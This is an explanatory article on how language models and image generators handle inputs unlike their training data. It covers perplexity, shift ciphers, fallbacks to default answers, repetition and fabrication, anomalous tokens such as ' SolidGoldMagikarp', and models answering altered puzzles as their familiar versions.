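# How language models and image generators respond to inputs unlike their training data

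## What it means for an input to be unlike the training data

Language models and image generators are programs that learn from very large collections of text and pictures. A language model, the kind inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text. An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A model's training distribution is the pattern of what is common and what is rare in the data it learned from. An input is out-of-distribution if its wording, task or correct answer is very rare in that data or absent from it.

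People often give models inputs unlike their training data, by accident or to see what will happen. Examples include a well-known riddle with one detail changed, a message in an odd cipher, a question about a novel that sold forty copies, and a request for a picture of a square circle. These inputs differ considerably from one another. The cipher has a definite solution, the square circle cannot exist, and the question about the novel may be written in ordinary English.

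### How the models work

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example of "This is preposterous!", where a model might receive the two common words whole and the rarer one in three pieces, "prepo", "ster" and "ous". At each position in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "I poured myself a cup of", a good model gives "tea" and "coffee" high probabilities and "gravel" a very low one. In training, the program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely next time. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

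Most image generators start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, each guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. Some newer ones predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text.

A model trained only to predict text may well continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add post-training to make the model an assistant. As Chang and Bergen describe it, they first train the model further on human-written examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people would be likely to prefer. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a further shift from solely minimising prediction errors towards maximising a reward. Post-training builds on the text predictor rather than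 replacing it, but it can change how the model responds to a strange input, for instance by making "I don't know" a more likely answer.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If a text has N tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, each computed from the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

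The product in the brackets is the probability of the whole text. The exponent averages over the tokens and inverts the result, so improbable texts get high numbers. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64. Inverting this gives 64, and the cube root of that, 4, is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. A text the model predicted with complete certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

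The number depends on both the text and the model, so the same sentence can score high with one model and low with another. Because it is an average, one bizarre word can have little effect on the score of a long, ordinary paragraph. It also measures wording rather than truth, so a smoothly written falsehood can easily score lower than a clumsy statement of fact.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

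An input can be unusual in ways other than its wording. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a system built to predict Internet text should be sensitive to how probable the input is, how common the task is, and how probable the correct output is, even in tasks with a single right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, on eleven tasks. These distinctions are still useful, though the scores are out of date.

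One task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To test the effect of rare wording, the researchers had GPT-4 encode ordinary and improbable sentences with a shift of 13. It got 21% of the ordinary sentences right and 11% of the improbable ones. The procedure is the same for any string of letters, so the wording would make no difference to a person working with pencil and paper.

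An input can be unlike the training data because it involves a rare task, even if that task is no harder than a common one. One example is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on Internet forums, and it appears online over a hundred times more often than a shift of 12, which is no harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12 the model produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version of this work, covered all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on the three most common shifts and below 3% on every other. Claude 3, a model from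 Anthropic, did well on some of the rare shifts, so the weakness varied between models.

A rare correct answer is the least obvious of the three. GPT-4 could reverse a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

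The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate output fits the input. In decoding a cipher, it should be zero for every candidate but one, so the second factor, how common the output is as text, should have no influence. But a neural network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the correct decoding a fit of 0.9 and a near miss a fit of 0.05, and that the near miss is a hundred times more common as a sentence. The correct decoding scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the near miss scores higher, at 0.05 × 100 = 5. GPT-4 made errors of this type. For example, it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" when decoding a message that some names "were chanted for security reasons".

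The same argument suggests why rare wording in the input harmed performance less than the other two factors. The probability of the output can affect the answer whenever the model is uncertain, whereas an unusual input matters mainly when the task depends on that exact input having appeared in the training data. On most of the tasks, the researchers found that the probability of the input had little or no effect.

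The remaining kind is a new combination of familiar parts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred experiments on language systems, calls handling these compositional generalisation, which means recombining elements learned earlier to get from a new input to its correct output. A request for the rules of chess as a sea shanty is probably new as a whole, although shanties and the rules of chess are both common. Most sentences longer than a few words are new in this sense, and a model that could not handle them would be useless. The difficult combinations are those where the usual way of joining the parts no longer works. Length can also make an input new. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) treats problems with more steps than the training examples as a separate kind of novelty, alongside new tasks and new formats.

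A single model can handle one of these kinds of unlikeness well and another badly. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% when using the first letters. But its accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was, ranging on the cipher from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between rare and common tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking for lists in reverse alphabetical order in which every word began with "i".

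It is unclear how far these findings apply to the models of late 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that every researcher interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller models, may not hold for the newest systems. A model that can run code can also solve the cipher easily, since a few lines of code decode every shift equally well.

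### Unfamiliar is not the same as unanswerable

An input can be ordinary text and still have no good answer. Probably nobody recorded the answer to "What did Jane Austen eat for breakfast on 3 March 1801?" The question "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she accepted it. "Which even number is also odd?" has no answer because no number can be both. All three questions use common words in common patterns, so a language model would not assign any of them an unusually low probability. "Waht is teh captial of Frnace?" is much more unusual as text, but it has an easy answer.

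So a question's perplexity does not indicate whether it is answerable or safe. A paradox may be insoluble yet familiar, as with "This sentence is false", which logic textbooks have discussed for generations.

The categories overlap in one important case, where unusual wording and a missing fact have the same cause. McCoy and colleagues asked models for the birthdays of public figures, and in this task alone, the probability of the input had a large effect in every model they tested. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it must have seen the date in training, and a rare name usually means that few training documents mentioned the person.

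### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Older machine-learning research could define clearly when an input was unlike the training data, because the experimenter had both the training data and the test data and could compare them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* writes the distribution of such data as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where x is an input and y its correct output, and either factor can change. If only p(x) changes, the inputs look different but the same answers remain correct. If p(y | x) changes, a familiar input needs a different answer. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, between unfamiliar vocabulary or style and words whose meaning has changed, such as a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

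The comparison is much harder for a model that has learned from a large part of the web. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary between what lies inside and outside the distribution "became blurry". A web-scale collection contains a little of nearly everything, so it is often more useful to ask how rare something is than whether it is there, and no level of rarity obviously marks the edge of the distribution. For example, Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds a syllable, has variants that differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. In one large public collection of text, McCoy and colleagues counted 68 descriptions that add "-way", 46 that add "-ay", 26 with "-yay", 8 with "-hay" and none with "-say". When the models had to write Pig Latin, their accuracy broadly followed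 that order, although the variants are almost identical.

The public collection stood in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Researchers usually face this problem. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume a test is new to a model without checking, often because the researchers had no access to the training data. The assumption may be correct, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. In the worst case, the data contain the test items themselves, a problem researchers call contamination.

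One approach is to study models whose training data are completely known. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses a family of small models trained on a single public collection of web pages, so anyone can check whether the answer to a question was in the training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors, then gave it stories with errors. To measure how far these stories departed from what the model had learned, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a mixture of a few features out of thousands. Stories with an error in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean ones, and the number rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words.

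The researchers then tested larger models on a standard multiple-choice exam. With errors in 5% of the words, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.01%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. These results are harder to interpret than those of the first experiment. The web is full of typing errors, so misspelt wording was rarer in these models' training data but hardly new to them. An error in the wrong place can also remove information needed to answer the question.

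### An exact definition from formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, so it allows a precise definition of "out of distribution". In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small models on several such languages. One consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and every a comes before every b.

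No string in the language begins with bbaab, so a prompt of bbaab has a probability of exactly zero under the training distribution. The model can't fix the order by adding letters, because a b already comes before an a. But the prompt has three b's and two a's, so the model can still make the counts equal by adding one a, which gives bbaaba. A model that does this follows one rule even though the prompt has broken the other, which the researchers call rule extrapolation.

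The probability of a next token, given a prompt, is the probability of the prompt with that token added, divided by the probability of the prompt. For the prompt bbaab, both probabilities are zero, so the training distribution does not determine how it should continue. The model still produces definite probabilities, as it does for any string, and they have to come from its design and how it learned.

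Which type of network did better depended on the language. A Transformer, the type behind most current language models, restored the equal count in 66% of cases, compared with 38% for an LSTM, an older type, and 15% for tokens chosen at random. On a language of b's followed by an even number of a's, the LSTM kept the number of a's even in every case and the Transformer in 7%, where chance would give 50%. But the Transformer managed only 16% on ordinary prompts from that language, so it had failed to learn the rule and had little to extend to unusual ones. These figures are all somewhat generous because the researchers recorded the highest accuracies the models reached.

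Mészáros and colleagues then asked what a model should do with such a prompt. They proposed an ideal predictor that considers every explanation consistent with the training data and gives more weight to simpler ones, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. No computer could run this predictor, but it shows that a different weighting would lead to a different continuation of bbaab, even after unlimited training data. Calling one continuation correct therefore requires a standard from outside the data. In everyday use, that standard usually comes from the prompt or from what the person evidently wanted.

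### Five ways of responding

Language models respond to unusual inputs in five broad ways. Correct generalisation is an output that does what the input asks, although the training distribution offered few or no direct examples. A fallback is a simpler or more typical output that a model produces when it can use little of the input. Familiar-form substitution means answering or drawing the well-known thing that the input resembles. Fabrication, which many writers call hallucination, is specific content that the model presents as fact without any basis. Abstention is a reply such as "I don't know" or "This question cannot be answered", and it does not include refusing a request because a policy forbids it.

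An invented prompt might read, "The island of Velm uses our month names in our order, but every month there has exactly 24 days. Which date on Velm comes 30 days after 20 March?" The answer is 2 May, because there are four days left in March, 24 in April, and the remaining two fall in May.

| Response | A possible output | What makes it this type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct generalisation | "2 May." | The answer follows from the 24-day months in the prompt |
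| Fallback | "Calendars vary from place to place, so it helps to count carefully." | The text would suit a hundred other prompts |
| Familiar-form substitution | "19 April." | This is the right answer for the ordinary calendar |
| Fabrication | "2 May, when the islanders hold their Lantern Feast." | The date is right, but the feast has no basis in anything |
| Abstention | "I have no information about Velm, so I cannot say." | The model declines to give a date |

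Real outputs often mix substitution and fallback, as the fabricated feast attached to a correct date suggests. GPT-4 made a small, plausible substitution when it wrote "changed" for "chanted". When McCoy and colleagues gave the same model a message with the rare shift of 10, it returned "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow, which had nothing to do with the message. That is closer to a fallback, in which the model has almost no usable estimate of how any output fits the input and so produces the most common text. Substitution and fallback differ in degree, depending on how much of the input survives in the output.

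An output also does not show how the model arrived at it. "19 April" could come from a slip in arithmetic, and "2 May" from a lucky guess. None of the five responses is right or wrong for every input. Abstaining is a mistake on the question about Velm, because the prompt contains everything needed to answer it, but abstaining would have been the only honest response if the prompt had asked for the name of the island's first king.

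## Falling back on a simpler or more typical output

GPT-4 fell back on a very common piece of text when it answered a message in a rare cipher with Hamlet's soliloquy. Research on simpler networks suggests this happens because a network that learns to make as few errors as possible also learns, in effect, what to answer when the input gives no useful information.

### The best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that sort inputs into categories or estimate a number. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards a single value. This was close to what the researchers call the optimal constant solution, the one answer that would do best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For N training examples with correct answers y₁ to y_N, and a loss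 function L that measures how bad a prediction is,

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)]

Suppose a company trains a network to sort customers' messages, of which 70% are complaints, 20% are questions and 10% are thanks. The network gives each category a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If messages then arrive in a script that the network can't process at all, it can only give every message the same three probabilities, and some choices of those probabilities lead to a lower average loss than others.

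| Complaint | Question | Thanks | Average loss on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.40 |

The loss in the middle row is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, and no other constant prediction has a lower loss. If the program then picks the most probable category, it will file every unreadable message as a complaint. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because an unreadable message fits all three categories equally well, so the choice depends only on how common each category is.

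The researchers tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a second, smaller network to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the second network could tell them apart, the closer the first network's predictions came to the best constant answer.

They traced the drift to how signals pass through a network's layers. After training, a layer responds strongly to patterns that were common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. Many layers also add the same numbers, called biases, for every input. When little signal is left, the biases largely determine the output. In the networks the researchers examined, the biases alone gave something close to the best constant answer.

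There were exceptions. Images of digits that the researchers had altered to fool a network produced stronger signals than unaltered images, and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a forum comment, suggests that predictions drift toward the constant only when a model can extract no relevant information from the input. The exceptions fit that suggestion, since the noise did carry a kind of information, though it was misleading.

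The best constant answer also depends on what training rewards. In one experiment with ten kinds of image, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −4, and declining to answer scored 0. Guessing a category without looking at the image would score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer was to decline. Networks that learned to predict these scores declined more often as the images became stranger, while ordinary classifiers almost never did. Under the same scoring, filing an unreadable message as a complaint would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so the company's network should decline too.

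### Defaults in language models

Post-training can change what a language model falls back on when an input is unfamiliar. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues studied this in Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They proposed that the default output comes from the post-training examples whose answers the model did not already know. The model struggles to learn those answers individually, but it can learn what they usually look like.

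In one version of the experiment, which used a multiple-choice exam, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly from A to D, the probabilities moved towards 25% for each option.

The researchers could also make "I don't know" the default reply. They trained one model to give that reply to the unfamiliar questions, and another to give it equally often but to questions chosen regardless of familiarity. Only the first model gave the reply more often as new questions became less familiar.

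Rewards had a similar effect. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining if abstaining also scores −3, and worse if abstaining scores 0. Models trained under the first scheme moved towards guessing and those trained under the second moved towards abstaining, which partly explains why models guess at facts.

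### Repetition, degenerate text and fabrication

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied three forms a fallback can take in longer outputs: repeating earlier text, degenerate text (which follows a repetitive pattern or rephrases what came before), and fabrication. They tested four families of open models, Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison of large and small models because they come in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same way.

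To make the models uncertain, the researchers wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted the models to list 25. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Another set of prompts asked about invented people, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. Most of the tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token.

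The smaller Pythia models recalled a few facts and repeated them. Larger ones recalled more, but also fabricated more of the remaining answers. When the subject was invented, fabrications made up about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and over 30% from larger ones. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters changed in the same way during training. It mainly repeated itself after a few billion tokens, then fabricated more as training continued. Training models to follow instructions also generally shifted them from repetition toward fabrication, although the largest Llama 3 model often stopped early or changed the subject.

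Within one output, a model usually went in the opposite order, giving correct answers first, then fabrications, then repetitions. Between the fabrications and the repetitions, the text gradually degenerated. In Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, distinct tokens typically make up 70 to 80% of the total, but in biographies by the weaker models their share fell below 50% after about 150 tokens.

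Larger models probably fabricate because they know enough to make a falsehood convincing. A model can invent a plausible manga title only if it has learned what manga titles are like. Without that knowledge, it can still copy the previous line, which already fits the list. A stronger model's fallback is therefore harder to spot, even though the model gets more answers right.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account of repetition. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the next step in the training data restates an earlier fact with probability p and is a useful new step with probability 1 − p. There are n possible new steps, each correct in a different one of n equally common situations. If a model can't tell the situations apart, the best it can do is give restating the fact probability p and each new step probability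 (1 − p)/n.

If the probability of restating the fact is p = 0.3 and n = 5 possible new steps share the rest equally, each new step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Although the training text moves on to a new step 70% of the time, restating the fact is the most probable single option, so greedy decoding picks it. This is again a best constant answer, here for one step of a text. At the next step the model faces much the same choice, so it can repeat the fact indefinitely.

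With the same probabilities, a model that instead samples its next step at random restates the fact 30% of the time, takes the correct step 14% of the time and takes a wrong one 56% of the time. Sampling breaks the loop, but usually by taking a wrong step. Ivgi and colleagues found this trade-off when they raised the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The models repeated themselves less, but they fabricated more and gave fewer correct facts.

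Repetition became less of a problem as chat models improved, but returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and a related one with 32 billion in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, the larger model whose solutions it had learned from, looped in only 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's answers were still much longer than its teacher's, so it still had trouble finding the useful steps.

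### Signs inside the network

Studies that used sparse autoencoders to count a model's active features found that strange inputs can activate more features than ordinary ones, even though signals weakened in Kang and colleagues' image networks. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary texts and gave them to Pythia-160m, a very small language model. The shuffled texts activated up to 81 more features on average than the originals, with the largest increase in the ninth of the model's 12 layers. Shuffling blocks of 30 words, which leaves most sentences readable, had a much smaller effect. Shuffled pieces of photographs also activated extra features in an image-recognition model, and even pure noise activated features that corresponded to recognisable kinds of object.

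The 2026 study of typing errors by Suresh and colleagues added a second sign, how badly the autoencoder reproduces the model's activity. Their score combines the two signs and gives more weight to rare features. A feature active in a fraction p of the training examples has a weight of log((1 − p)/p), which is 0 for a feature active half the time and about 4.6 for one active 1% of the time. In the small model trained on clean stories, the average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for the same text with errors in half the words.

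It is less clear that the extra features cause mistakes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of active features rose as typing errors lowered the model's exam score, but the typing errors could have caused both changes separately. Also, the autoencoder learned from ordinary inputs, so it may simply need more features to describe unfamiliar activity.

A 2025 experiment by Suresh and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly. They had Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles, and used another program to score each summary for unsupported content. The features that were active while the model read an article explained about 27% of the variation in these scores. They then switched off the ten features, out of 16,384, that were most closely linked to fabrication. Among the worst quarter of the summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the most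 fabricated. This suggests that the features contribute to fabrication, although part of the drop could come from selecting the worst cases. The articles were also ordinary, so the experiment does not show that strange inputs lead to fabrication in the same way.

Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 open models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They measured how far apart each model places every pair of texts in its internal representation, then calculated how well two models' distances agreed, with 1 meaning that they ranked all the pairs in the same order. Each condition had 750 items.

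Agreement was highest for natural sentences. It was about 0.48 for sentences with one noun, verb or adjective replaced by an invented word, 0.38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, and 0.34 for sentences with all content words replaced by invented ones. Lists of invented words scored lowest, at 0.31.

The lower figures could mean that each model interprets odd text in its own way, or that there is less in such text for the models to agree on. The models may still have made sense of it, since capable models can often work out passages full of invented words. Even for lists of nonsense words, agreement was 0.31, well above zero, so the models were not reducing every input to the same internal state. A simple output therefore need not mean that the network has ignored the input.

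### Tokens that a model has almost never met

Developers choose a model's list of tokens before they train it, often using a different collection of text. If a string is common in that collection but almost absent from the training data, the model ends up with a token it has learned almost nothing about. Such a token is an extreme kind of unfamiliar input, even when the rest of the prompt is ordinary.

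Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found many such tokens in the list that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. The tokens seemed to come from places such as Reddit, online shops and the logs of computer games. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to other tokens with evasions such as "I can't hear you", with insults, or with unrelated words spelled out. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that ChatGPT had trouble repeating. OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by mid-February 2023.

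The evasions resemble a default response, but "distribute" and the insults do not. The model's answers varied, possibly because an untrained token still enters the network as a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers give the network an arbitrary signal rather than no signal.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used token embeddings to find rarely trained tokens automatically. In many models, a token's input embedding gets a real update only when the token appears in the training text. Otherwise it stays small or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually small embedding suggests that the token was rarely trained. They then prompted the models to repeat each suspect token, and counted it as confirmed if the model's probability of producing it stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

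Comparisons between models support the explanation about mismatched data. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's token list but comes from another developer, had 200 confirmed tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". The two tested versions of GPT-2 had 49 and 67, not including " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the token list from the model's own training data, had only 10.

Similar tokens have turned up in later models. In Willison (2023), *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, GPT-4 reads a Reddit username as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Willison (2025), *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes DeepSeek models taking " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that GPT-5, asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", gave a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Because the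 two meanings are close, the model had probably learned something about the token, and it seems not to have fallen back on a default output.

### Telling a fallback from a sound guess

A plain answer to a strange input may also be a sensible guess about what the user meant. Someone who types "bsite" has probably left off the beginning of "website", and an assistant that allows for such errors is easier to use than one that takes them literally. Of the 374 tokens that ChatGPT had trouble repeating, Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 as "merely confused". Their examples resemble "bsite", with ChatGPT turning "ysics" into "physics" and "ignty" into "sovereignty".

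If a model is guessing what the user meant, making the user's intention clearer should change its output, which shouldn't happen if it is falling back on a more typical one. ChatGPT could easily produce strings such as "bsite" under other prompts, so it may have been correcting an apparent mistake, even though the prompt asked for an exact copy. The other 133 tokens are harder to explain this way, because a user who asks for a copy of a username doesn't want the word "distribute".

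Ivgi and colleagues' lists raise a similar question, since a model might name 25 Olympic colours only because the prompt asked for 25. When the researchers removed the number from their prompts, the models still continued past the correct answers, so the request for 25 items was not the only cause of the extra ones. From the smallest to the largest Pythia models, the average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and fabrications rose from 2.9 to 6.2. These Pythia models also had no post-training as assistants, so it is doubtful that their answers were shaped by what a user might want.

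The best evidence that a model is falling back on a default answer is that its answer to the same question changes when its training changes. For example, Llama 2 drifted towards answering B or C on exam questions. Nothing in those questions suggested either letter, and the drift came from the answers to other questions in post-training.

Typing errors are a less clear case. They lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's score on the exam, even though its written reasoning usually mentioned them. However, some of the misspelt questions may no longer have been answerable.

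When an input contains no usable information, a fallback is also a sound guess, as when "complaint" is the best label for an unreadable message. The two differ only when a competent reader could have got more out of the input than the model did. A direct test would word the same request in an ordinary way and an unusual way, check that people understand both, and then add a sentence ruling out the obvious misreading. If the model handles the ordinary version but still gives the fallback answer to the unusual one after the clarification, a guess about the user's meaning is no longer a good explanation for that answer.

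## Treating an unusual problem as a familiar one

Familiar-form substitution occurs when an input closely resembles something well known and the model responds to the well-known version instead. This is almost the opposite of what causes a fallback. If someone changes one detail of a famous riddle, nearly all of the text is still familiar, and only the correct answer is new. Image generators make similar errors, and so do chatbots that call a solvable puzzle a paradox, but riddles and sums are easier to study because each has a definite answer.

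### The hundred lockers

An old puzzle starts with 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens every locker. The second closes every second one. The third changes every third locker, closing it if it is open and opening it if it is closed. The pattern continues until 100 people have passed. The solver has to work out how many lockers are open at the end.

Person number k touches a locker only if k divides the locker's number exactly. Locker 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), so it changes six times and ends up closed. Divisors usually come in pairs, such as 2 × 6, which makes the number of changes even. Square numbers are the exception because one divisor pairs with itself. Locker 9 has the divisors 1, 3 and 9, so it changes three times and ends up open. There are ten square numbers from 1 to 100, so the answer is 10.

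*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes the locker puzzle trivial by ending it after the second person. That person closes the 50 even-numbered lockers, leaving the 50 odd-numbered ones open. Google's Gemini still answered 10, which is the answer to the original puzzle, where 98 more people open and close lockers. The third person, for example, closes locker 3, and the fourth reopens locker 4.

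The researchers simplified 97 well-known puzzles in this way, changing as little of the text as they could, and graded the answers by hand. Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%. Reasoning models generally lost less. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, dropped the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

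Graders found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 written solutions. In 22 of those 38, o1 copied the original solution almost exactly and reached a wrong answer. One of the puzzles was a psychology question that asks whether a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is a bank teller, because two facts together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 referred to the "classic form" of the question, repeated the explanation about two facts, and chose the bank teller, even though neither option in the altered question combines two facts.

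The researchers rewrote 64 of the problems in a new setting with the same logic, to check whether the models could solve such easy problems at all. In one puzzle, whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, the purple and yellow ones can pair off until all of them are maroon. In the rewritten version, fans of three football clubs change allegiance by the same rule.

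| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, so the familiar wording probably caused some of the errors, but the table may exaggerate the wording's effect. The instructions for simplifying a puzzle were to try another edit if the first one did not mislead large models, which lowers the scores in the third column. The researchers also had models write the new settings, and had a problem rewritten if the model that wrote it could not solve it, which raises the scores in the last column.

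### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

An experimenter can also keep the task the same but change a rule that people normally take for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed eleven of these "counterfactual tasks" in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They reasoned that a model with a general method should do about as well under the new rule as under the usual one if the two versions are equally hard.

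One task was addition in other number bases. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10. The published version of *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example 27 + 62. In base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, and the answer is 100.

The researchers also checked that the models had understood each rule, here by asking for the number after a given one. GPT-4's results, with a prompt to think step by step on the additions, were as follows.

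| Base | Gives the next number | Adds two-digit numbers | Adds them after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. This suggests that the model's success depended more on how often a rule appeared in its training data than on how similar the rule was to the usual one.

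GPT-4 did even worse on a chess task that asked whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. It got 87.8% right on a normal board. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its score fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could always state where the swapped pieces stood.

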